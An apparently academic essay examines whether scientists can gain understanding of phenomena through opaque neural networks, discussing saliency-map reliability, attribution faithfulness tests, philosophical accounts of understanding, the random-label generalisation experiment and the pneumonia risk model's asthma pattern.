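Sullivan nearly grants this when she says that the importance of particular features becomes more salient once scientists try to reduce link uncertainty. The Negative Thesis still stands if saliency testing already tells scientists enough about these features, as Sullivan held in the original paper.

### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input affect a network's output. In its simplest form it is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Let S be the score that the network gives to one class, such as "7", for an image with pixels x₁ to x₇₈₄. The map consists of the 784 numbers

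∂S/∂x₁, ∂S/∂x₂, …, ∂S/∂x₇₈₄.

Each number is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel gets brighter and the others stay the same. A program usually displays these numbers as a heat map over the image.

Räz and Beisbart object that such a map is local. It describes how f̂ behaves very close to one image, and a similar-looking image may have a very different map. We can see the problem with a function of only two inputs:

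g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂.

The gradient of g is (x₂, x₁). At the point (1, 0) this is (0, 1), so the map gives x₁ zero weight although g depends on it. The map is correct at that point, because changing x₁ makes no difference as long as x₂ is 0. But at (1, 1) the gradient is (1, 1), and x₁ matters as much as x₂. Suppose x₁ stands for a gene and x₂ for exposure to a toxin, and they cause a disease only in combination. For a patient who has the gene but has not been exposed to the toxin, the map gives the gene no weight. A researcher who took this as a finding about the disease would wrongly conclude that the gene is harmless.

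Some popular refinements do no better here. Gradient-times-input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input, which gives (0 × 1, 1 × 0) = (0, 0). Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, typically an input of zeros, and multiplies the average by the distance from the baseline. This also gives (0, 0), so neither method gives any weight to either input.

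Yet Integrated Gradients passes one common test perfectly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes the test, which checks whether the weights add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline. Here the sum and the difference are both zero. The survey notes that methods designed to guarantee this equality pass trivially.

Scientists could collect many maps and try to infer how the network behaves in general. This is easy with g, since a few maps suggest that each input's weight equals the value of the other input. Räz and Beisbart reply that a real network may require a huge number of maps.

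Even a correct saliency map doesn't show how the network uses what the map highlights. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes Cynthia Rudin's complaint that saliency maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". If a map highlights a mole, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network relied on its colour, border or size.

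### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Räz and Beisbart also doubt that the maps are reliable for a single image. Their evidence comes from two tests that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, both in single layers and cumulatively from the output layer down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

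A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Suppose someone randomly shuffled the diagnoses for a set of CT scans, trained a new network on them and got the same explanations as before. Those explanations could not have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input had mixed results. In maps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs, which separate pixels that raise the score from those that lower it, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon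 as the randomisation began.

The outline remains visible partly because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. A black background pixel has the value 0, so its product with any gradient is also 0, and the shape of a digit shows up in the map even if the gradient is pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

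These results are less damaging to Sullivan than they may seem, because the plain gradient passed, and that is what Räz and Beisbart mean by a saliency map. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network and its training, not that it is accurate.

The tests are also open to question. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of randomising the weights depend on the task and the images. In its modified tests, each image contains several objects but only one determines the label, so a good map should highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these tests.

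### How faithful attribution methods are

Saliency maps are a kind of attribution method, which assigns credit for an output to parts of the input. An attribution is faithful if it correctly reflects what the model does. Researchers cannot check this against a known answer because, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, experts who can mark where a tumour is cannot mark which evidence the network relied on. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and the recent results are mixed.

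Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, they put a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In a second, they put it on half the images regardless of the animal, and in a third they left it out. The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their chance of ranking a dog and a cat correctly was 0.92 on images like those they were trained on, but 0.79 on images where the watermark was uninformative.

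If attribution methods show what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more weight in these networks than in the others. Clark and colleagues tried five methods and found only a tiny difference. Whether the test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the weight given to that area, while how the network was trained explained at most 3%. The watermark stood out even in maps for networks trained without any watermarks.

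This makes one well-known success less impressive, in which researchers used one of these methods to show that a network was recognising horses partly by a photographer's watermark. They may have been right about the network, but the map would probably have highlighted the watermark whether or not the network used it. The five methods tested did not include plain gradients, Grad-CAM or LIME (the method behind the example of the wolves and the snow), so the experiment doesn't show whether those have the same problem.

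Some of the weight on the watermark may also be justified. Even a watermark that carries no information about the animal changes the pixels, and a network may have to use the watermark to correct for that change. A map could then accurately show what the network uses and still mislead a scientist who assumed that every highlighted area contains information about the animal.

Grad-CAM did fairly well in an experiment in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026). The experiment compared seven methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The researchers removed the parts of each scan, starting with those that each method's map marked as most important, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. A lower average confidence means a better map.

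When they removed parts by blocking them inside the network, the average was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and 0.512 for a random ranking. When they painted the parts black instead, the figures were 0.347 and 0.355, so Grad-CAM looked hardly better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the painted scans were too unlike normal ones to be a good test. If so, some maps carry information about what a network uses. But most methods highlighted the lesion in malignant scans even though their scores differed greatly, so a radiologist cannot pick out the faithful maps by eye. The network was also right only 57% of the time, and the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

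Attribution methods may also be better at measuring how much a feature matters than at identifying the direction of its effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. For SHAP, a widely used method that divides an output among the inputs, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.28 for how much a feature mattered and near zero for the direction of its effect. This experiment cannot show whether the same holds for medical networks, but if it does, a researcher using SHAP could not tell a risk factor from something that protects against the disease.

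The results also depend on what researchers mean by "faithful". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In an invented example, a network adds 0.6 to a patient's score for a disease if her record contains entry A, entry B or both, and 0.3 if it contains entry C. A patient with all three scores 0.9. One explanation of her score names A and another names C.

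| Test | Explanation "A" | Explanation "C" | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the named entry | score falls to 0.6 | score falls to 0.3 | A |
| Delete only the named entry | score stays at 0.9 | score falls to 0.6 | C |

Keeping only the named entry tests how close that entry alone comes to producing the score, and deleting it tests whether the score depends on it. Both tests reveal something true about the network. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement of faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that people should justify their choice of test by what they need the explanation for. This fits well with Sullivan's view that the relevant details depend on the question. But it means that scientists must decide which fact about f̂ they need before they can tell whether a map supplies it.

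Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, describes a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods can sometimes do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), the proof shows that under very general assumptions a large positive attribution does not establish that a feature is important for the prediction. Oh adds that methods tailored to a specific task can be much more reliable.

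### The defence of post-hoc explanation

Attribution methods are post-hoc explanations, which people add to a trained model and which only approximate how it works. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model any more. This argument seems too strong, because an explanation can be accurate while leaving out most of the network, just as a subway map can show every connection correctly without being a subway.

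Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations in medicine by pointing to their benefits. In one experiment, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw saliency maps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. But Hatherley and colleagues also report that people can trust empty explanations about as much as real ones, and that explanations may fail to reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation.

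The experiment on prediction matters more for the Negative Thesis than the one on lesions. People who can predict how f̂ responds to a changed input have a modest version of what they have with n!, but radiologists can become more accurate without understanding either the network or the disease any better.

Oh writes about science rather than the clinic, and argues that approximate explanations can produce knowledge if researchers acknowledge their limits and test what they suggest. The main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who applied several attribution methods to networks trained on images of pancreatic tissue. The maps led them to examine how close fat cells lie to the islets, the clusters of cells that release insulin and other hormones. They measured the distances in micrometres and, using statistical models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass, found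 that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells.

This is a real finding whether or not the maps were faithful, because other researchers could repeat the measurements without the network. But it gives little support to Sullivan's claim that saliency testing reveals how a network works at a high level, because a map that merely traced the outlines of fat cells could have prompted the same measurements.

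## What counts as understanding, and what the thesis then claims

Klein and colleagues found that the islets of people with type 2 diabetes lie closer to fat cells. Whether they now understand diabetes better depends on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Negative Thesis is almost trivial on some accounts of understanding, and Räz and Beisbart think it is false on others.

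An invented case makes the accounts easier to compare. A hospital trains a network on its patients' records to predict who will become anaemic, or short of healthy red blood cells, in the coming year. Ruth is 68, has arthritis and takes ibuprofen every day. The network gives her a high score, and eight months later she is anaemic. The ibuprofen had damaged her stomach lining, and an ulcer formed and bled slowly. She lost iron faster than her meals replaced it, so her body could not make enough red cells. Real doctors know that ibuprofen can do this, but in this case nobody has found out yet. Ruth's doctor knows her score and how well the network did on its test set, and wants to understand why Ruth became anaemic.

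### The feeling of understanding

If a colleague tells the doctor that blood gets tired with age, she may feel she has her answer. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century, distrusted talk of understanding because a poor explanation can also resolve someone's puzzlement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Understanding*, 2021). The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't.

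Philosophers now mostly separate this feeling from understanding. Henk de Regt, who did much to revive the topic, argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. So scientists' reports that a disease suddenly made sense to them because of a network, or a heat map of what it attends to, are weak evidence for the Negative Thesis.

### Four accounts of understanding

De Regt's own account makes understanding depend on theories. As Höhl sets it out in *Scientific Understanding*, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the data and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a particular context if they can tell roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. De Regt counts any set of principles that guides research as a theory, so the physiology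 of blood and iron qualifies. A doctor who knows that physiology can see at once that faster bleeding would make the anaemia worse.

Nobody can foresee the network's scores in this way, so it is not an intelligible theory. De Regt also thinks that scientists must understand a theory before they can use it to understand a phenomenon. If the network takes the place of the theory, this requirement contradicts the Negative Thesis. But the doctor can use the network without treating it as her theory. Suppose it leads her to notice that many anaemic patients take ibuprofen, and she works out the rest from what she knows about stomachs and iron. Her explanation rests on physiology, which she finds intelligible, and the network's opacity is irrelevant to de Regt's criterion. His account counts against the thesis only where the network itself has to serve as the theory.

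De Regt also claims that scientists who don't understand a theory cannot make successful predictions with it and can only guess. Networks cast some doubt on this claim, since the doctor uses one to predict anaemia quite well without an intelligible theory of it. De Regt could reply that she isn't using a theory at all, but then successful prediction requires less understanding than he suggests.

Kareem Khalifa's account is simpler. Understanding why something happened means knowing a correct explanation of it, and people understand it better the closer they come to such knowledge. The doctor is far from an explanation when she knows only the score. She comes closer if she learns that the ibuprofen was the cause, and closer still if she also learns about the ulcer and the lost iron. Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities, but thinks they are just the ones scientists ordinarily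 use to test explanations.

It is unclear how far along this scale someone must be to understand at all. Bradford Skow argues that a person can know that litmus paper turned red because somebody dipped it in acid, and still not understand why it turned red, because she doesn't know how acid does that. Stephen Grimm objects that this would rule out most everyday understanding. People seem to understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, though few know the mechanism. On Grimm's view, the doctor who knows only that ibuprofen caused Ruth's anaemia understands it at least a little, whereas on Skow's she does not yet understand it.

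Alison Hills asks for more than knowledge of a cause. On her account, the doctor understands why Ruth is anaemic if she correctly believes that slow bleeding explains it and also has six abilities, which Beisbart lists. Applied to Ruth, they are the abilities to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why Ruth is anaemic;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude from the bleeding that Ruth is, or probably is, anaemic;
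- draw the right conclusion about a similar case, for example that a man who bled a little for one day probably isn't anaemic;
- give the right explanation when she hears that Ruth is anaemic;
- give the right explanation of a similar fact, for example that a young woman is anaemic because of heavy periods.

Requiring these abilities excludes people who have merely picked up the right answer. A receptionist who overhears that Ruth is anaemic "because of the bleeding" has a correct belief about what explains her anaemia, but may not be able to do anything with it.

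With only the score, the doctor lacks the belief and most of the abilities. She could try to make up for some of the missing abilities by using the network, for example by deleting the ibuprofen from a copy of Ruth's record to see whether the score falls. This looks a little like drawing a conclusion about a similar case, but Beisbart doubts that it is enough. At best, the doctor and the computer would understand the anaemia together, whereas people usually want to know what scientists understand by themselves. A lower score would also show that the network's answer depends on the ibuprofen entry, but the network might use ibuprofen only as a sign of arthritis. The doctor could reliably get new scores but would still have no explanation to follow or put in her own words.

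Hills, Khalifa and de Regt all describe explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is the case. Jonathan Kvanvig describes objectual understanding, which is understanding of a whole subject, such as anaemia or the American Civil War. It consists in grasping the connections between the subject's parts. Some of these connections may be explanatory, but others may be logical or merely probabilistic, as when two things tend to occur together.

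The doctor can get some of this from the network. She can try it on altered records and check the results against the hospital's data, and may learn that anaemia is more common among people who have arthritis, take ibuprofen or have frequent blood tests. She then knows more about how anaemia is distributed among her patients, even if she cannot say why any of them has it. She could not have learned this from the score alone. Kvanvig requires the person to grasp the connections, so it is not enough for the network's weights to encode them.

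In *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019), Baumberger defends a more detailed version of this idea. To understand a subject, someone must be sufficiently committed to a theory of it. How well she understands the subject depends on how well she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how good her reasons for accepting it are. The theory may classify things without explaining them. This seems right. A doctor who can tell several kinds of anaemia apart understands anaemia better than one who can't, even if she doesn't know what causes any of them.

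But objectual understanding can be demanding. Someone who didn't know any of the causes of anaemia would understand it rather poorly, so a thorough objectual understanding of a disease would include explanatory understanding of it. Räz and Beisbart say only that networks can provide "some degree of objectual understanding", and that qualification is important.

### What could have happened and what did

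A how-actually explanation of Ruth's anaemia has to identify what produced it, which was the ibuprofen, the ulcer and the loss of iron. A how-possibly explanation only has to identify something that could have produced it, such as her arthritis. Chronic inflammation makes the body hold iron back from the production of red cells, so people with severe arthritis can become anaemic without bleeding. This explanation is coherent, fits Ruth's record and is true of some other patients, but it isn't what happened to her.

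The difference matters because a doctor who blamed the arthritis might treat it with more ibuprofen. She could not discover her mistake from the network's accuracy, because both explanations predict anaemia in patients like Ruth, most of whom have arthritis and take ibuprofen.

Räz and Beisbart give an example from archaeology. Researchers have written computer simulations that reproduce facts about the history of the Anasazi, a people of the American Southwest. If the simulated people do not interact as the real ones did, the simulation does not explain what happened to the Anasazi, however closely its results match the historical record.

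Philosophers disagree about how much understanding a merely possible explanation gives. On Khalifa's account, it gives understanding only if it comes close to a correct explanation. De Regt allows more, but only because working through possible explanations can make a theory more intelligible. Räz and Beisbart don't try to settle this, because they need only the premise that a how-possibly explanation gives a weaker form of understanding than a how-actually one, which is hard to deny. A doctor who knows that anaemia can come from bleeding or from inflammation understands something about anaemia and knows what to test for, but she does not yet understand why her patient Ruth has it.

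### Whether understanding must rest on truths

A how-actually explanation does not have to be true in every detail. If it did, scientists would understand very little, because most of their explanations contain deliberate falsehoods, such as the assumption that a plane is frictionless or that buyers are perfectly rational. Elgin (2023), in *An Anatomy of Understanding*, argues from this that objectual understanding in science cannot consist only of true beliefs. Scientists understand their subjects through models and idealisations that distort them.

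Elgin compares an idealisation to a paint sample, which may differ slightly from the shade it stands for but still shows what that shade is like. Michael Strevens thinks that idealisations help because they leave out what makes no difference. The ideal gas law falsely treats the long-range forces between molecules as zero, but these forces are too weak to affect the relation between pressure and volume that the law explains. Angela Potochnik puts more weight on the interests of scientists, who pick out a few causal patterns in a complicated world and misrepresent the rest.

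This dispute does not by itself support the Negative Thesis. Even if false models can give understanding, it doesn't follow that a network that gets the causes of a disease wrong can give it too. The doctor might picture Ruth's body as a tank of iron with a tap and a drain. That picture is false in many ways, but it is right about what mattered, that more iron left than came in. The story about inflammation gets that wrong. On Strevens's view, a falsehood is harmless if it concerns something that makes no difference, and on Potochnik's, scientists can still get right the pattern they are interested in. Someone who treats a network as a useful idealisation of a disease therefore needs some idea of which parts of it are distorted, and that takes knowledge of the network, the disease or both. Beisbart leaves the dispute about truth open and excludes only explanations that are wrong in all respects.

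A related disagreement, over whether understanding can come about by luck, matters more to the thesis. Suppose a heat map highlights the ibuprofen in Ruth's record because of a quirk of the method, although the network ignored that entry. The doctor trusts the map, considers what ibuprofen might do to a stomach and reaches the correct explanation. Kvanvig thinks that understanding can come about by luck like this, as long as the person's view is accurate and fits her evidence. His example is a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a history book into a truth. Duncan Pritchard objects that the source has to be reliable. If Kvanvig is right, the doctor understands Ruth's anaemia although she is badly wrong about the network. If Pritchard is right, she needs further support, such as an examination that finds the ulcer. Either way she could come to understand the anaemia without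 correcting her mistake about the network, but on Pritchard's view her understanding would depend largely on the examination.

### What Räz and Beisbart find in Sullivan's paper

Sullivan does not say exactly what it means to understand a phenomenon with a network. So Räz and Beisbart identify three achievements that she credits to networks: accurate prediction, how-possibly explanation and help in finding hypotheses. They then ask how close each comes to explanatory understanding.

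Nobody disputes that some networks predict accurately. Räz and Beisbart also think it very plausible that accuracy is necessary for explanatory understanding, because a network cannot help to explain a phenomenon that it fails to reproduce. This is right only if the required accuracy is fairly low. Most people who take ibuprofen do not become anaemic, so a good network might have put Ruth's risk at only 10%, and the ibuprofen would still be the reason she became ill. Beisbart allows for this in a later paper by requiring that an explanation let scientists predict the phenomenon or its probability.

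Accurate prediction is not enough for understanding. If doctors order blood tests when they suspect anaemia, the number of tests a patient has had will predict anaemia very well without explaining it. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle, the thing through which people grasp the object, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a petrol gauge and a map. The gauge shows a driver that the tank is half empty, but not why. A map of Manhattan shows how the streets connect. Someone who only reads off a network's scores is using it as a gauge. If "understanding" meant only that, the Negative Thesis would be true, but it would only mean that people can predict diseases with networks they don't understand, which they already do.

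How-possibly explanations get closer to explanatory understanding. Räz and Beisbart find it reasonable to treat them as necessary for it, since an explanation of what did happen also shows what could have happened. They don't think a how-possibly explanation is sufficient for much explanatory understanding, for the reason the arthritis story illustrates. They also aren't convinced that Sullivan's networks provide how-possibly explanations. Her main example, Deep Patient, is supposed to show how one can predict a range of diseases from medical records. Räz and Beisbart object that this is a question about predictive modelling, so an answer tells us how prediction is possible, not how any of the diseases is possible.

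They seem to be right. Sullivan herself writes that a how-possibly explanation highlights a possibility about the causes or dependencies of a phenomenon. Schelling's model does this, because it describes preferences that could divide a town. Deep Patient's success at predicting schizophrenia does not identify anything that could cause the illness. Similarly, the slow bleeding explains how a well-fed woman can become anaemic, but not how anaemia can be predicted from records.

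Sullivan could reply that Deep Patient's success does reveal something about the disease. If people's records had no connection with whether they later developed schizophrenia, no network could predict it from them. So there must be some dependency, perhaps through shared causes or doctors' decisions. That is true, but we learn very little about the disease from it. A how-possibly explanation should suggest what the dependency might be. To get that from a network, researchers have to find out which entries it relies on and then think of how those entries could be connected with the disease. They can often do this today by altering inputs and drawing on their medical knowledge. The Negative Thesis is therefore probably true on this reading too, although Deep Patient doesn't show it.

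The last achievement is help in finding hypotheses, which Räz and Beisbart call a heuristic role. Sullivan stresses this role in her case studies, for example when she suggests that the melanoma classifier may find new visual patterns for doctors to investigate. Räz and Beisbart agree that networks play this role, and they also call it a necessary condition for understanding. Doctors have understood many diseases without a network, so they presumably mean that a network can give scientists understanding only if it at least gives them some useful information.

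Help of this kind is far from sufficient. A network doesn't even have to be accurate to suggest a good idea. If the hospital's network wrongly gave high scores to everyone who takes ibuprofen, a doctor might look into why and discover the ulcers. On this reading the Negative Thesis is again true, because it requires only that networks contribute something useful to research. Räz and Beisbart think the heuristic role of machine learning deserves more attention from philosophers and does provide a kind of understanding. They object that Sullivan claims understanding in the introduction without any such qualification.

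The two remaining readings are Räz and Beisbart's own. If "understanding" means some degree of objectual understanding, they find the Negative Thesis much more plausible, since networks can reveal correlations or simply add to what people know about a subject. The more demanding reading requires accurate prediction and something close to a how-actually explanation. They reject the thesis on this reading because they think scientists know too little about why networks succeed to get such explanations from them.

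| What "understanding" means | The Negative Thesis on this reading | Does it hold? | Is it interesting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prediction | Scientists can predict phenomena with networks without understanding the networks better than now | Yes | No, since nobody disputes it |
| How-possibly explanation | They can find possible causes of a phenomenon in this way | Probably, but Deep Patient is a poor example | A little |
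| Help in finding hypotheses | They can get useful ideas for research in this way | Yes | Not very, though such ideas matter to science |
| Some objectual understanding | They can grasp some connections within a subject in this way | Plausibly | Somewhat, but it leaves out why things happen |
| Explanatory understanding | They can come close to a correct explanation of why something happens in this way | No, according to Räz and Beisbart | Yes, because explanation is a central aim of science |

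### Whether the demanding reading is fair to Sullivan

Sullivan could object that she never accepted the last row. She explicitly sets aside whether understanding requires explanation, and she mentions Peter Lipton's view that it may not. She also writes that her arguments do not depend on any positive account of understanding or explanation. She asks whether people can still "gain insight about a phenomenon" when they lack information about the model, and insight sounds less demanding than a nearly correct explanation.

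Other parts of her paper support the demanding reading. She adopts the view that explanation aims at understanding, with the slogan "explaining why helps us to understand why", and she describes her central question as one about explanations that use opaque models. Her treatment of Schelling fits only this reading, because she thinks his how-possibly explanation is not enough for understanding why real cities are segregated. If a possible explanation were enough for what she means by understanding, link uncertainty would not be much of an obstacle, because a model can provide one without evidence from any actual city.

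Beisbart's later paper goes too far, though, in claiming that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations. She admits that Deep Patient does not yet provide any, but she says this is because the link is missing, not because the model is opaque. She holds that the model can explain how a disease develops once researchers have secured the link. This claim about how-actually explanation is the part of her position that Räz and Beisbart most need to refute. A fairer criticism is that she gives no convincing example of a network that provides such an explanation. Even the melanoma classifier mainly helps doctors explain why a mole needs a biopsy.

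Sullivan's general work on understanding doesn't suggest a low standard either. Many epistemologists think that understanding why something is so involves abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions. In *Understanding*, Sullivan argues that these are the same kind of abilities that people need for ordinary knowledge of facts, rather than practical know-how. This makes the abilities less mysterious, but understanding still requires them, and the doctor who has only Ruth's score cannot construct an explanation of her anaemia.

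Sullivan means her argument to work without any particular account of understanding. If it does, it should work for explanatory understanding too, so her critics are entitled to test it there. The thesis would probably survive if she restricted it to possible explanations and useful correlations. But she began by asking whether scientists who turn to networks are giving up understanding for something else. People who worry about this probably accept that networks can find correlations. They worry that scientists will have correlations and predictions but no longer know why things happen, and the weaker versions of the thesis don't address that worry.

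So the demanding reading is fair, provided that it doesn't require a complete explanation. Schelling's model doesn't give one of any real city, and neither do most of the models that scientists rightly value. Critics can still require scientists to come reasonably close, and here the disagreement between Skow and Grimm matters. Suppose the doctor understands why Ruth is anaemic if she knows that the ibuprofen caused it. Then the Negative Thesis has a reasonable chance even on the demanding reading. Beisbart grants that researchers can sometimes identify a partial cause by running a model on many different inputs, without knowing its inner workings in detail, if they know that the model gets the relevant correlations right and that the data leave out no other important cause. But if the doctor also has to know about the ulcer and the iron, she needs much more than a list of the inputs that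 matter, and a defender of the thesis has to show that she can get the rest without learning more about the network.

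## Why the thesis fails for explanatory understanding

Räz and Beisbart think the Negative Thesis is false if understanding a phenomenon means coming close to a correct explanation of it. Many networks predict well, but researchers cannot fully say why. Räz and Beisbart argue that this ignorance keeps scientists from turning a network's predictions into explanations. Their argument has three main premises:

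- (A) Scientists gain explanatory understanding with a network only if it helps them to find something close to a how-actually explanation.
- (B) A network can help in this way only if its success depends on features that explain the phenomenon.
- (C) Scientists cannot tell whether its success depends on such features unless they know better than they do now why networks generalise and which features they use.

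They conclude that scientists need to understand networks better than they currently do.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a network could rely on the right features without anyone knowing it. Räz and Beisbart mistakenly write at one point as if not knowing why networks succeed meant that some of them succeed for the wrong reasons. But the argument is easy to repair, because an explanation only helps people who have it. If the network that gave Ruth a high score relied on her ibuprofen and nobody knew this, her doctor would have the score but no explanation.

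Premise A only spells out the demanding reading of "understanding", so the dispute is really about B and C.

### An experiment with random labels

To show that scientists don't know why networks generalise, Räz and Beisbart cite a well-known experiment from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on two standard collections. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, including cats, frogs and trucks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images in 1,000 classes. The researchers then gave every training image a random label and trained the same kinds of network again. One cat might now be labelled "truck" and the next "frog", so the networks could not learn from the labels what cats look like.

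It would be natural to expect training to fail, or at least to become very slow. It took only somewhat longer than before. These are the results for two versions of a network called Inception, without any of the usual techniques against memorising:

| Images | Labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
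| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that helped with new images. They had memorised the training set, which the network could do on CIFAR10 even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise.

The results were awkward for the standard theory of why trained models work on new cases. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give a clear account of it. Let L_S(h) be the share of the training examples that a function h gets wrong, and L_D(h) the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Training picks h from some class H, such as all the functions that a network could compute with different weights. If H is not too flexible and there are enough examples, then with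 high probability

|L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H.

So whichever function training picks, its error on the training examples is a good guide to its error on new ones. The margin ε shrinks with more examples and grows with a more flexible class of functions.

There are several measures of flexibility. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of examples that its functions can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels. To compute it, a researcher gives each of n examples a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, finds the function in H that matches these labels best, and averages the result over all such labellings:

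R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

Each term σᵢh(xᵢ) is 1 if h matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A class that can match every random labelling therefore scores 1, the highest possible value. The theory then gives no useful limit on the error for new examples. Zhang and colleagues had more or less measured this quantity, and their results suggested it was close to 1 for many networks.

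Moreover, these measures have the same value for a given network and set of images whether the labels are true or random, so they cannot explain why the gap between training and test accuracy is so much larger with random labels. On CIFAR10, Inception's gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Uniform stability, which measures how sensitive a training procedure is to the replacement of a single example, has the same problem because it also does not depend on whether the labels are true.

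Techniques meant to prevent memorising did not explain the difference either. Randomly cropping the images and penalising large weights together raised test accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a network trained with dropout and the weight penalty still learned 91% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352 and this network would have 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights. Their Inception network for CIFAR10 had 1,649,402 weights.

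Researchers have proposed many explanations in the ten years since the experiment, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a prominent group of them is still incomplete. The experiment supports the claim that scientists in 2022 did not fully know why networks generalise.

It is less clear why a psychiatrist should care, since she can check on test patients that her network has not just memorised its training data, even if she can't explain why it hasn't. Räz and Beisbart answer that a network can do well on test patients by using a pattern that does not explain the disease.

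### The pneumonia model

Their example comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers compared several ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. They hoped to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, in 86% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the network gave the higher risk score to the one who died. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, did so in 77% of pairs.

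The project used multitask networks, which learn to predict several things at once, though Räz and Beisbart present the model as a deep neural network. Caruana and colleagues mention deep networks only when discussing the methods available two decades later. The difference probably doesn't matter much, since a deep network trained on the same records could easily have learned the same pattern.

The project also tested a program that learns rules people can read. It was less accurate than the networks, but on one dataset it learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was surprising because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the data. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

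The researchers inferred that if the rule program had learned the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". This seems plausible, since the logistic regression model had also learned it, but nobody found the pattern by examining the networks.

The researchers rejected the networks because they worried about what else the networks might have learned besides the asthma pattern. They could have dealt with that pattern by, for example, removing asthma from the inputs or leaving asthmatics out of the training data. But perhaps pregnant women also received better care than most patients, and a network would recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients, because anyone could see its weight for asthma and correct it.

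This worry turned out to be reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up separate contributions from 46 features and ten pairs of features, so a doctor can look at a graph of each contribution. It found the asthma pattern again. It also predicted a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern nobody had noticed in the original study. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

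In the slides of a later talk, Caruana (2017) describes a model trained on data from a million patients that does extremely well on its test set. He insists that it is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. But this is a claim about safety, and doctors could accept both it and the Negative Thesis.

### Why both sides claim the case

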